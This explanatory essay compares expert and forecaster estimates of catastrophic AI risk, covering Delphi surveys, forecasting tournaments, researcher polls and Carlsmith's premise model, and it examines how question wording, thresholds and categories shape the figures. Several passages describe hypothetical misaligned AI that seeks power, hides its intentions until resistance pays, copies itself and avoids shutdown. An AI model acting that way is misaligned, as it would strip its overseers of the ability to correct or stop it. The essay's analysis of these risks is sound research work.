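In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) describe a larger attempt to fill this gap. They organised a Delphi study, an anonymous expert survey with several rounds, at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland. In September 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part. In October and November, they saw the distribution of the group's answers and other people's comments, and could change their own ratings. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed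 all three rounds.

The experts considered 24 categories of risk from the repository compiled by Slattery and colleagues. Each expert rated severity only for the categories they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each category, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. According to MIT FutureTech's *severity likelihood heatmap*, the question was "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" over the five years to 2030. In this study, a catastrophe means more than a million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation.

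Experts gave answers for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations do nothing about AI beyond their existing practices. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

| Category | Catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | 95% interval | With pragmatic mitigations | Experts in this field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9 to 26.4% | 12% | 120 |
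| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1 to 27.5% | 12% | 84 |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1 to 24.8% | 11% | 80 |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0 to 21.6% | 7% | 68 |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9 to 18.1% | between 5 and 10% | 71 |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that could cause mass harm, intentionally or not, through abilities such as deception, weapons design or spreading copies of themselves. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who use AI as a weapon. "Competitive dynamics" means a race in which developers or states release unsafe systems to get ahead.

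The intervals come from repeatedly redrawing the panel at random from the experts who took part. They show how much an average depends on which experts were in the group, but not how far the whole group may be from the truth. Even by this measure, the half-point gap between the top two categories is too small to show which ranks higher, and the interval for false information slightly overlaps the one for dangerous capabilities. Partly different groups of experts also rated the rows, so a gap between two rows could reflect who rated them.

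The 21.5% average for dangerous capabilities could come from a panel in which everyone says about 20%, or from one in which a quarter say 80% and the rest say 2%. Saeri and colleagues report that experts differed most over how much probability to put on the catastrophic level, especially for risks with little historical precedent, such as misalignment and power centralisation. They had a rule for declaring consensus on other questions, but did not apply it to severity. The experts did agree on much about vulnerability and responsibility. They generally rated users and the public as the most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility to governments and the developers of general-purpose AI.

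The experts also interpreted the categories differently. In their comments on misalignment, some predicted that by 2030 AI systems would be able to carry out long cyberattacks on infrastructure on their own. One expected many narrow systems, each slightly misaligned, to cause smaller economic and social damage, and others doubted that AI has goals. Experts who gave the same rating may therefore have had different outcomes in mind.

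### Which five risks came first?

Saeri and colleagues picked the five categories in the table because they had the highest average severity. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* says, not quite accurately, that they stood out with higher probabilities than the rest. Misalignment, at about 17%, and governance failure, at about 14%, both had a higher chance of catastrophe than false information.

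Average severity is the probability-weighted mean of the severity levels, which are numbered from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). A risk that is certain to cause severe harm scores 4. A risk with an even chance of catastrophic or minor harm scores 3.5, even though only this second risk could kill more than a million people. This scoring treats the step from severe to catastrophic as equal to the step from negligible to minor. It also barely separates the five leading risks, which score between 3.44 and 3.49.

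The ranking changed again when experts assumed pragmatic mitigations. The estimate for competitive dynamics fell from 16.6% to 7%, while environmental harm stayed at 12%, the same as dangerous capabilities and weapons. Inequality and unemployment also remained above 10%, at 11%. Experts may believe that a race between developers is easier to restrain than the demand for electricity, but Saeri and colleagues caution that the risks with the highest figures also had the most room to fall. The description of the mitigations was deliberately brief, so one expert may have imagined a few safety tests and another a strict licensing system. One participant wondered how much of the reductions came from a habit of changing estimates by round numbers such as 5 or 10%.

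All 272 experts also saw the full list of 24 categories and could choose up to three that worried them most over the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8% of the experts chose it. Power centralisation followed with 23.5%, then disinformation and influence with 22.1%, and loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities with 21.6% each. If everyone had chosen three categories at random, each would have received about 12.5%, roughly half the leading category's share.

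These choices do not closely match the severity ratings. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the concerns but twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside an expert's own field may attract attention because they are prominent, or that experts care about things the severity scale did not measure.

### A million deaths or $100 billion

The severity scale had to cover ten kinds of harm, and each level had a separate definition for each kind. Harms within one level can be very different, as the top two levels show.

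| Kind of harm | "Severe" | "Catastrophic" |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | up to one million | more than one million, or a threat to humanity's existence |
| Financial loss | $100 million to $10 billion | $100 billion to more than $10 trillion |
| Infrastructure | national collapse, such as several cities without power | continental or global collapse, such as several countries without power |
| Democracy | breakdown of institutions and an authoritarian takeover | global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |
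| Privacy | privacy collapses across a society | total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

If a loss of $100 billion is as bad as a million deaths, each death is equivalent to a loss of $100,000. When the United States Department of Transportation decides whether a safety measure is worth its cost, it values preventing one death at more than $13 million. At that value, a million deaths would equal a loss of more than $13 trillion, which is more than 130 times the $100 billion threshold.

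Categories whose harm is mainly economic can therefore reach the top level much more easily. One expert pointed out that a million software engineers each losing a year's salary of $100,000 would count as catastrophic on this scale, even in a future that went well overall. Another wrote that cyberattacks already cost more than the catastrophic threshold. An expert on misalignment imagined an AI system that runs laboratory experiments, creates a virus and kills humanity. If each of these experts put 20 points on "catastrophic", their answers would look the same in the results.

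The financial threshold can also be counted in different ways. Some experts worked with losses of $20 billion a year, which add up to $100 billion over five years, while others may have pictured a single event. The question did not specify which to use, or whether to count all harm that involves AI or only harm that would not have happened without it. Criminals already stole a lot of money before chatbots existed, so an expert on fraud could give a very high or a very low figure depending on which harm they counted.

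Axios reports the experts' estimate for such a threshold as a "one-in-five chance" that AI will either acquire dangerous abilities with weapons or do enough damage to kill millions of people. But the experts' estimate could also cover a financial loss in which nobody died, so the study does not estimate the chance of a million deaths. It also does not estimate the chance of an existential outcome, because the top level includes disasters from which humanity would recover.

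Neil Thompson, who directs MIT FutureTech, argues in MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) that the nuclear power and aviation industries would treat risks of 10% as intolerable. This is a good reason to take the answers seriously, but the comparison works only if both sides use the same threshold for a catastrophe. In 2016 the Japanese government put the cost of the Fukushima nuclear accident at about $190 billion, which would make it a catastrophe in the study's sense. The government attributes one death to radiation from the accident, although the evacuation led to many more. Most people would not class the accident with a pandemic that kills several million.

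Saeri and colleagues acknowledge these problems in their limitations section. They suggest that authoritarian lock-in may be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after pilot tests because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. This left a gap, and one expert asked which level to choose for a loss between $10 billion and $100 billion. They needed some common scale to compare the 24 categories. Asking about each kind of harm separately would have required up to 480 sets of ratings per expert instead of 48.

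The limitations section also notes that the participants were specialists in AI risk with no proven skill at forecasting. Some had volunteered through a public form, and such volunteers may be more worried than their colleagues. Each expert rated the dangers they knew best, which may also be the ones that worry them most. About 79% of the sample came from Europe or North America. These biases could inflate all the percentages together, in which case the ranking might still be correct. They could also differ between categories, for instance if people who study weapons are more pessimistic by temperament than people who study privacy.

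### Why the 24 figures cannot be added

Experts gave 18 of the 24 categories at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. These chances can't be added to get an overall probability, because they total at least 180%. MIT Sloan warns against combining them into one figure because the categories overlap and their scenarios may interact.

A hypothetical pandemic shows how the categories overlap. A company releases an AI model before testing it properly because a rival is about to release its own, and no regulator has the power to stop it. Terrorists then use the model to design a virus that kills two million people. This single catastrophe belongs under competitive dynamics, governance failure, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks, so anyone who adds up the categories counts it four times. Competitive dynamics and governance failure are conditions that made the disaster possible, so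 it makes little sense to ask whether "governance failure" is more likely than "weapons".

Multiplication does not solve the problem either. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 85%

But the risks in the study are probably far from independent. At the other extreme, every catastrophe could fall into the category with the highest figure, with the other categories describing some of the same events. The chance of at least one catastrophe would then be 21.5%. A single person whose beliefs matched the averages could consistently put the overall chance anywhere from 21.5% to 100%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask experts for the overall figure, and nobody can calculate it from the answers they collected.

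### How the categories decide the winner

Overlap makes totals meaningless, but even without overlap a ranking can mislead, because it depends on how the categories are divided. Suppose that experts give misuse 40%, AI takeover 35% and war 25%. If the organisers then split misuse into terrorism (15%), crime (13%) and state repression (12%), AI takeover comes first, with more than twice the figure for any kind of misuse, although no expert has changed their mind.

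Something like this may have happened to the top concerns in the Delphi study. Harms from false information and persuasion fall under three categories: false information, disinformation and influence, and loss of consensus reality. Disinformation was chosen by 22.1% of the experts and loss of consensus reality by 21.6%, but these percentages do not show how many experts chose both. The share who chose at least one could be as high as 43.7%, if no expert chose both, or as low as 22.1%, if everyone who chose loss of consensus reality also chose disinformation. Weapons were chosen by 26.8%, so a single category for information might have come first by a wide margin or stayed behind weapons.

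The weapons and cyberattacks category could also have lost its lead if it had been split in two. Saeri and colleagues note that it includes both national programmes for autonomous weapons and individuals who misuse ordinary AI tools. Many readers would consider these at least as different from each other as disinformation is from the loss of a shared reality.

Sorting outcomes by how they end, for example in extinction, collapse or dystopia, avoids most of the overlap, because a given future normally has only one such ending. The categories still have no natural size, since dystopia could be split further by whether humans or machines are in charge. The best division depends on the decision it is meant to inform. A health ministry needs the total probability of engineered diseases, whoever designs them, whereas a company that trains AI needs the total probability that systems escape its control,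 whatever they do next. The two could hold the same beliefs about the future and correctly reach different conclusions about which danger is most likely.

### What is a typical bad outcome?

Even with agreed categories, "the typical outcome" could mean several things. Imagine that a forecaster considers only futures in which AI causes serious harm and assigns these probabilities:

| Deaths | Probability | Contribution to the mean |
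|---|---|---|
| none | 60% | 0 |
| ten million | 30% | 3 million |
| eight billion | 10% | 800 million |

The mode, which is the most likely single outcome, is no deaths. The median is also no deaths. If the forecaster lined up a hundred such futures from the fewest deaths to the most, the first sixty would have none, so the middle of the line would too. The mean, however, is

0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 million + 0.1 × 8 billion = 803 million

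A newspaper could accurately report that the typical AI disaster in the forecaster's scenarios kills nobody, or that the average death toll is 803 million, even though none of the scenarios has that death toll.

Somebody betting on what a bad outcome will look like should use the mode, but a government that cares equally about every death and wants to know how much prevention is worth needs the mean. The mean death toll, 803 million, is nearly 10% of the world's 8.2 billion people, so a randomly chosen person would have about a 10% chance of dying if one of these bad futures came about.

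The answer also depends on what counts as a bad outcome. If the forecaster counts only futures in which somebody dies, the first row drops out and the other probabilities rise to 75% and 25%. The median is then ten million deaths and the mean is about two billion. A survey that sets its threshold at a million deaths would therefore find a much deadlier typical case than one that also includes large financial losses, even if the respondents to both held the same beliefs.

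Deaths are also the wrong measure for some of the worst outcomes. The 60% without deaths could include both a two-year banking crash and a permanent, bloodless tyranny, and a death count would treat them as equal. Comparing that tyranny with mass deaths on a single scale would require judging how many deaths are as bad as permanent tyranny. The Delphi study had to build the same kind of judgement into its top level.

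The mean depends almost entirely on the least likely row. If the forecaster lowers the probability of eight billion deaths from 10% to 5% and adds the other 5 points to "none", the mean falls by 400 million, while the mode and the median stay at zero. Raising the deaths in the middle row from ten million to twenty million would add only 3 million to the mean. Two experts could therefore agree on the most likely outcome, and on nearly everything about the milder disasters, but differ by hundreds of millions of expected deaths because one thinks the worst case is twice as likely as the other does.

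## How likely do experts and forecasters think the worst outcomes are?

An expert's view of the worst case can outweigh everything else in a forecast, so several research teams have asked about it directly. The medians they collected range from one in a million to about 50%. Much of this range exists because the teams asked different people about different events, deadlines and conditions. But forecasters who answer the same question still disagree widely, and months of debate have hardly changed their minds.

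### The persuasion tournament of 2022

The best-known comparison is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* explains that the institute, which studies how to improve predictions, brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. The experts came from fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease, and about 30 of them specialised in AI. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-term questions.

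In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. The median AI expert gave AI a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance of causing extinction. The superforecasters' medians were 2.1% and 0.38%, as The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) reports.

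Participants also estimated the probability of extinction by earlier dates. For 2030, the AI experts' median was 0.02% and the superforecasters' was 0.0001%, or one in a million. For 2050, the medians were 1.1% and 0.03%.

These forecasts are now mainly of historical interest. The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the superforecasters did not expect very capable AI soon. They gave only about a 20% chance that Nick Bostrom would declare by 2050 that artificial general intelligence existed, meaning AI about as capable as people across most mental tasks. Anyone who now expects such AI sooner has a reason to revise the other forecasts too.

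### Slow and rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a regular group called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* presents the ninth round, held in May and June 2026. The institute asked the panel about a catastrophe directly caused by AI, of the same size as the tournament's, and asked separately about two possible futures. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

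If progress is slow, the median expert gives this catastrophe a 0.08% chance by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If it is rapid, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%. In their written explanations, the experts mostly agree that rapid progress is more dangerous because governments and societies would have less time to adapt. They disagree about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to impose protective rules before a tenth of humanity could die.

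An expert's overall figure depends on how likely they consider rapid progress. Suppose that only these two futures were possible, and that a person whose beliefs matched the medians gave the rapid one a 25% chance. Their overall figure for a catastrophe by 2100 would be

0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%

Even someone certain of rapid progress would arrive at a probability of 10%, slightly less than the 12% that AI experts gave in 2022 without assuming rapid progress. The two panels had different members, so the lower figure does not show that experts have become less worried.

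If AI progress is rapid, the experts' median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 is 15%. The institute also calculated what share of this risk each expert attributed to AI. The median share was about two thirds if progress is rapid and 30% if it is slow.

LEAP also asked about a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave it a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Superforecasters were more pessimistic than experts about disasters of this size, so general confidence in AI cannot explain the low probabilities of extinction they gave in 2022.

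Few surveys ask about tyranny. LEAP comes closest with a question about how many of the world's ten largest economies will be authoritarian in 2040. China and Russia already are, and the median expert gives about a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight will join them if AI progress is rapid. Such regimes could later fall, so this is not a forecast of permanent tyranny.

### Surveys of AI researchers

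AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, sends its surveys to thousands of people who have published at leading AI conferences. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents its latest survey, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The 1,489 people who answered a question about extinction or a permanent, severe weakening of humanity gave a median probability of 10% and a mean of 18%, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* ("There is a chance of human extinction, says a former researcher at major AI labs"). The American commentator Richard Hanania writes that a quarter of the answers were 1% or less and a quarter were 25% or more.

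*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the previous survey, which had 2,778 respondents in 2023. Different respondents answered different versions of the question. One version asked how likely it was that progress in AI would one day lead to human extinction or to an equally lasting and "severe disempowerment" of humanity. Its 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. This version set no deadline, but the median was also 5% for a version limited to the next 100 years.

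A third version of the question was about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. This is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome, so a consistent person could not consider it more likely than the outcome as a whole. Yet AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods lists four such questions from 2023, and only this one had a median above 5%, at 10%. The people who answered it may have been slightly more worried by chance, but more likely, naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine.

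Opinion may have changed less than the rise in the median, from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, suggests. People tend to give round numbers, and when many answers are exactly 5% or 10%, a small change in opinion can move the median from one to the other. The mean rose much less, from 16.2% to 18%.

The results also depend on who replied. About a tenth of the people contacted for the 2024 survey did so, compared with 15% in 2023. A commenter on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, suspected that researchers who are not worried about AI had less reason to open the survey. Half of the answers in 2024 were 10% or more. The share of everyone contacted who would give such an answer could range from about 5%, if all the people who didn't reply would have answered lower, to about 95%, if none of them would have. Neither extreme is plausible, but the response rate alone does not rule them out.

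A poll at Harvard University shows how much self-selection could matter. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers of people who had come to hear about existential risk from AI to a question adapted from the 2023 survey. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range. The organisers had changed the question slightly, asking about "unimpeded" AI advances and offering ranges to choose from, but most of the gap between this result and the survey's probably comes from who attends such an event.

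Researchers also worry most often about harms other than extinction. Deepfakes were the most common concern in the 2023 survey, shared by 86% of respondents, DailyAI reports. Manipulation of public opinion and engineered weapons each concerned more than 70%. These answers are compatible with a 5% median for extinction, because a respondent can be very concerned about a harm that is almost certain but that society would survive.

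### Forecasts made by AI

A new project called the Automatic AI Risks Outlook (AIRO) tries to use smaller disasters to learn about larger ones. Researchers can check forecasts of small disasters within a few years, whereas nobody would be left to check a forecast of extinction that came true. Tim Harford wrote in the Financial Times in September 2026 that the project's AI forecasting systems estimate the chances of AI causing losses of increasing size, from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to 10% of the world's population. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research made superforecasters known, is involved in the project.

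According to Harford, the systems put the chance of AI killing about a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. These estimates are broadly similar to those of LEAP's experts, who gave between 0.08% and 1% for 2030 and between 1% and 5% for 2050. Harford also reports that the systems put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%.

How well small losses predict large ones depends on whether both have the same causes. In records of past wars, those with ten times as many deaths have been roughly a third as common. A disaster that kills 10% of humanity is about 16 million times as deadly as one that kills 50 people, so if AI disasters followed the pattern of wars, it would be thousands of times less likely. But LEAP's experts consider it only between 12 and 62 times less likely by 2050. Either they find it hard to think consistently about rare events, or they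 expect the largest disasters to happen in a different way, such as an AI system seizing power. In the second case, a decade of small accidents would be a poor guide to the risk of a very large one.

AI systems now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. They did much worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, and many important questions about AI risk are conditional.

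Language models' answers may also be copies of human ones. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put AI Impacts' 2023 question to 241 language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. The median answer was 10%. The middle 90% of the models' answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0 to 70% for the human researchers. When the models had to pick the most likely cause from a list of four, 88% of their answers were loss of control over AI.

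This agreement probably doesn't show that the models' answer is right. The models' explanations for their figures mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of cases, and Kauk concludes that the models are unlikely to have made independent estimates. Their training data contain the published polls, so treating their 10% as new evidence would count the polls twice. More expensive models gave higher figures, from about 7% for a typical model at the lowest prices to 13% at the highest. Kauk considers it possible but unproven that more capable models draw on some knowledge of what they can do.

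### The figures side by side

| Outcome caused by AI | Deadline | Who answered | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | 2050 | LEAP experts, 2026 | 62% |
| | 2050 | LEAP superforecasters, 2026 | 70% |
| More than 10% of humanity dead within five years | 2030 | LEAP experts, 2026 | 0.08% (slow progress), 1% (rapid) |
| | 2050 | LEAP experts, 2026 | 1% (slow), 5% (rapid) |
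| | 2100 | LEAP experts, 2026 | 2% (slow), 10% (rapid) |
| | 2100 | Tournament AI experts, 2022 | 12% |
| | 2100 | Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 2.1% |
| About a billion people dead | 2030 | AIRO's AI forecasters, 2026 | below 0.5% |
| | 2050 | AIRO's AI forecasters, 2026 | below 5% |
| Extinction | 2030 | Tournament AI experts, 2022 | 0.02% |
| | 2030 | Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 0.0001% |
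| | 2100 | Tournament AI experts, 2022 | 3% |
| | 2100 | Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% |
| Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | none | AI researchers, 2023 | 5% |
| | none reported | AI researchers, 2024 | 10% |

All of these figures are medians except AIRO's. The last two rows can't be compared directly with the others because only they include futures in which people survive but permanently lose control.

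Individual estimates range from the investor Marc Andreessen's 0% to Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99%. Elon Musk's is around 20%, according to Scribner. The nonprofit Palisade Research interviewed 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies, SMARTmania reports. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, which he considers absurdly high. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that people who work on safety are overrepresented.

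The highest of these figures often have conditions that others leave out when repeating them. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) mentions that Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave extinction a 70% chance within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. It also notes that Irving specified no period in his interview.

Selection affects the estimates of small groups of forecasters as well as those of individuals. The Irish Times mentions nine expert forecasters who in 2023 gave a 30.5% chance that AI would kill most of humanity by 2200. The 89 superforecasters in the tournament gave a 2.1% chance to a less deadly event by 2100. The extra century can hardly explain the whole gap.

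### How much comes from the question?

Headline figures differ in several ways at once. Comparing pairs of medians that differ in only one way helps show how much each difference matters.

| What changes | What stays the same | Medians | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome: extinction or 10% dead | AI experts, by 2100 | 3% and 12% | 4 |
| Deadline: 2030 or 2100 | AI experts, extinction | 0.02% and 3% | 150 |
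| Condition: slow or rapid progress | LEAP experts, 10% dead by 2100 | 2% and 10% | 5 |
| Wording: any cause or loss of control | AI researchers, 2023 | 5% and 10% | 2 |
| Group: superforecasters or AI experts | extinction by 2100 | 0.38% and 3% | 8 |
| Group: superforecasters or AI experts | extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% and 0.02% | 200 |

The deadline has by far the largest effect of the four changes to the question. Two published figures could easily differ by a factor of a thousand if they have different outcomes, deadlines and conditions, even if the same person gave both. Such differences explain, for example, why the experts in the Delphi study gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by 2030, which includes financial losses of $100 billion, while the tournament's superforecasters gave a one in a million chance of extinction by the same year.

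The last two rows show that AI experts and superforecasters disagree even when they answer the same question. The typical estimates of the two groups differ by a factor of eight for 2100 and by a factor of 200 for 2030, so they disagreed more, in relative terms, about the near future.

Matching the questions does not always bring two figures closer. LEAP's experts thought that if an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage happens, there is a one-in-four chance it happens by 2031. Combined with their 62%, this implies a probability of about 15% by that year. Most events that meet the Delphi study's threshold would also meet this lower one, so the Delphi figure should be smaller, but it is larger. The Delphi experts may have counted the total cost of many small crimes, which LEAP's experts would not consider one event, or they may have been more worried.

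Differences between the questions also explain little of the gap between Williams's 70% and LEAP's estimate. LEAP's median expert gives only a 1% chance by 2030 to a far less deadly outcome, even if progress is rapid. Williams assumes that nobody regulates or slows down AI, whereas LEAP's experts could allow for government action. To explain the gap by this difference alone, one would have to think that action within three years is nearly certain both to happen and to work.

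The format in which people answer can also affect their estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% among those who answered in percent, but less than one in ten million among those who answered in odds (one in some number) after seeing examples of very unlikely events. People without a settled opinion seem to choose a figure that looks small on the scale they are given. In percent that is often 1 or 5, although either would be very high for most other causes of death. AI Impacts asked for percentages, which may have raised its figures, but experts who have thought about the subject are probably less easily influenced.

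### The spread on a logarithmic scale

Most of the superforecasters' answers would clump near zero on an ordinary chart from 0 to 100%, but they spread out on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the probability by ten. Their highest estimate for extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times their lowest, excluding answers of exactly zero. Most of the AI experts' answers were spread fairly evenly from about one in a thousand to near certainty. The eightfold gap between the two groups' medians is therefore small compared with the disagreements within each group.

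Some disagreements on this scale matter little in practice. A one-in-a-billion chance of losing 8.2 billion people means about eight expected deaths, and a one-in-a-million chance means about 8,200. A government might reasonably ignore the difference. Going from 0.3% to 3% is a much smaller step on the logarithmic scale, but it raises the expected deaths from about 25 million to about 250 million.

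The logarithmic scale also understates disagreement among high estimates. Irving's 50% and Yampolskiy's 99.99% appear close together because one is only twice the other, but they imply that humanity's chance of survival is one in two and one in 10,000, respectively. Converting probabilities to odds before taking the logarithm treats both ends of the scale equally. On that scale, Irving is as far from Yampolskiy as he is from someone who gives extinction a 0.01% chance.

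About three quarters of the respondents to AI Impacts' latest survey gave at least 1%, a level of risk that few people would accept for any other technology. Hanania therefore goes too far in concluding from the survey that the field "can't agree on anything". These respondents disagree about whether the danger is serious or overwhelming, but they may not need to settle that to support the same policies. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

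### When sceptical and worried forecasters exchange arguments

The persuasion tournament was designed to test whether experts and superforecasters disagreed this much just because they had not heard each other's best arguments. Participants first made their own forecasts, then discussed them in teams drawn from their own group, and later in mixed teams. The organisers offered rewards for persuading others. After months of discussion, the groups had barely moved closer together, and they differed most on AI.

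In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and a narrower subject. They chose 11 experts in relevant fields who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. At the end, the worried group's median was 20%, more than 160 times the sceptics' median of 0.12%. Neither group had moved substantially towards the other.

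Both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work. They disagreed about what would happen next. The sceptics expected change to be slow enough for people to notice problems and correct them, as they usually have in the past. The worried group thought that systems more capable than people would be too unlike earlier technologies for that experience to help much.

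Rosenberg and colleagues also asked the participants to find events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best candidates was whether independent testers would find that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But the participants' answers implied that learning the result would, on average, narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues later interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters for *Conditional Trees* (2024) and drew up 75 forecasting questions intended to be more informative about the risk.

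The philosopher Carissa Véliz thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, but she writes in her book *Prophecy*, quoted in The Irish Times, that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless". The structured debate partly supports her, since well-informed people spent weeks on the question and their estimates still differed by a factor of more than 100. But the debate also showed that they disagreed about something specific, namely how quickly AI will change the world and whether people can keep up.

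Rosenberg and colleagues also asked both groups for the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. This question covers milder outcomes and a much longer period than the earlier one, so it is impossible to tell how much each change contributed to the agreement. But most of the sceptics evidently thought that AI could do harm, though the worst was unlikely to happen this century.

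## Can a probability be calculated from the steps that lead to an outcome?

Sceptical and worried forecasters have argued for months over single figures for long chains of events, and hardly moved. Another approach is to write down the chain, estimate each step separately and calculate the total. If an outcome requires A, then B, then C, its probability is

P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

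Each probability is for a step given that the earlier ones have happened. A burglar who has climbed the fence is probably more skilled than the average burglar, so the estimate for the lock should use the success rate of burglars who got over the fence. Similarly, someone estimating a late step towards an AI catastrophe has to imagine a world in which all the earlier steps have happened, which may be very different from today's.

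The multiplication is exact, but most of the estimates being multiplied are degrees of belief. Breaking the outcome into steps can improve them only by making people think about one question at a time.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) applied this method to one pathway, in which AI systems with the wrong objectives permanently disempower humanity by 2070. The systems he considers outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. They also make plans and understand what they could gain from power over people.

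| Premise (each assumes those above it) | Estimate | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power in very harmful ways, for example causing over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 13.5% |
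| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

There are arguments on both sides of the 40% estimate for permanent disempowerment. Carlsmith expects that people would respond to serious incidents with recalls, new laws and perhaps international agreements, and points out that humanity has refrained from cloning people. But the response could come too late if AI improves very quickly. Careful developers might also fall behind reckless ones, and a system might behave well for years because open resistance was not yet worth the risk.

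In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for the premises. Raising the first five estimates by 5 or 10 points each, to 75%, 90%, 50%, 70% and 50%, roughly doubles the total, to 11.2%. Few people could say with confidence whether their credence in such a premise is 40% or 50%.

Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker where Carlsmith worked, asked other researchers to review his report and give their own figures. Splitting the question into steps didn't produce agreement. Their totals ranged from the philosopher David Thorstad's 0.00002% to at least 77% from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, almost four million times as high.

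Breaking an outcome into steps can still help people find out what they disagree about and which evidence would matter. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) matches its own claims to Carlsmith's premises, so readers can see which step a finding supports. For example, evidence that AI systems understand their own situation does little to show whether people could regain control after an incident.

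### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the opposite end. These three philosophers ask how humanity could survive, and find four main ways:

- Technical plateau: the science is too difficult, so AI never becomes extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals prevent it from destroying humanity.
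- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each fails half the time, whatever happened to the others, the probability is 0.5^4, or 6.25%. If each fails 90% of the time, it is 0.9^4, or 65.6%, and if each fails only 10% of the time, it is 0.01%. In practice the four need not be equally reliable. Someone who gives the technical plateau a 10% chance, a ban 20%, alignment 50% and oversight 40%, each on the assumption that the ones before it failed, arrives at

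0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 21.6%

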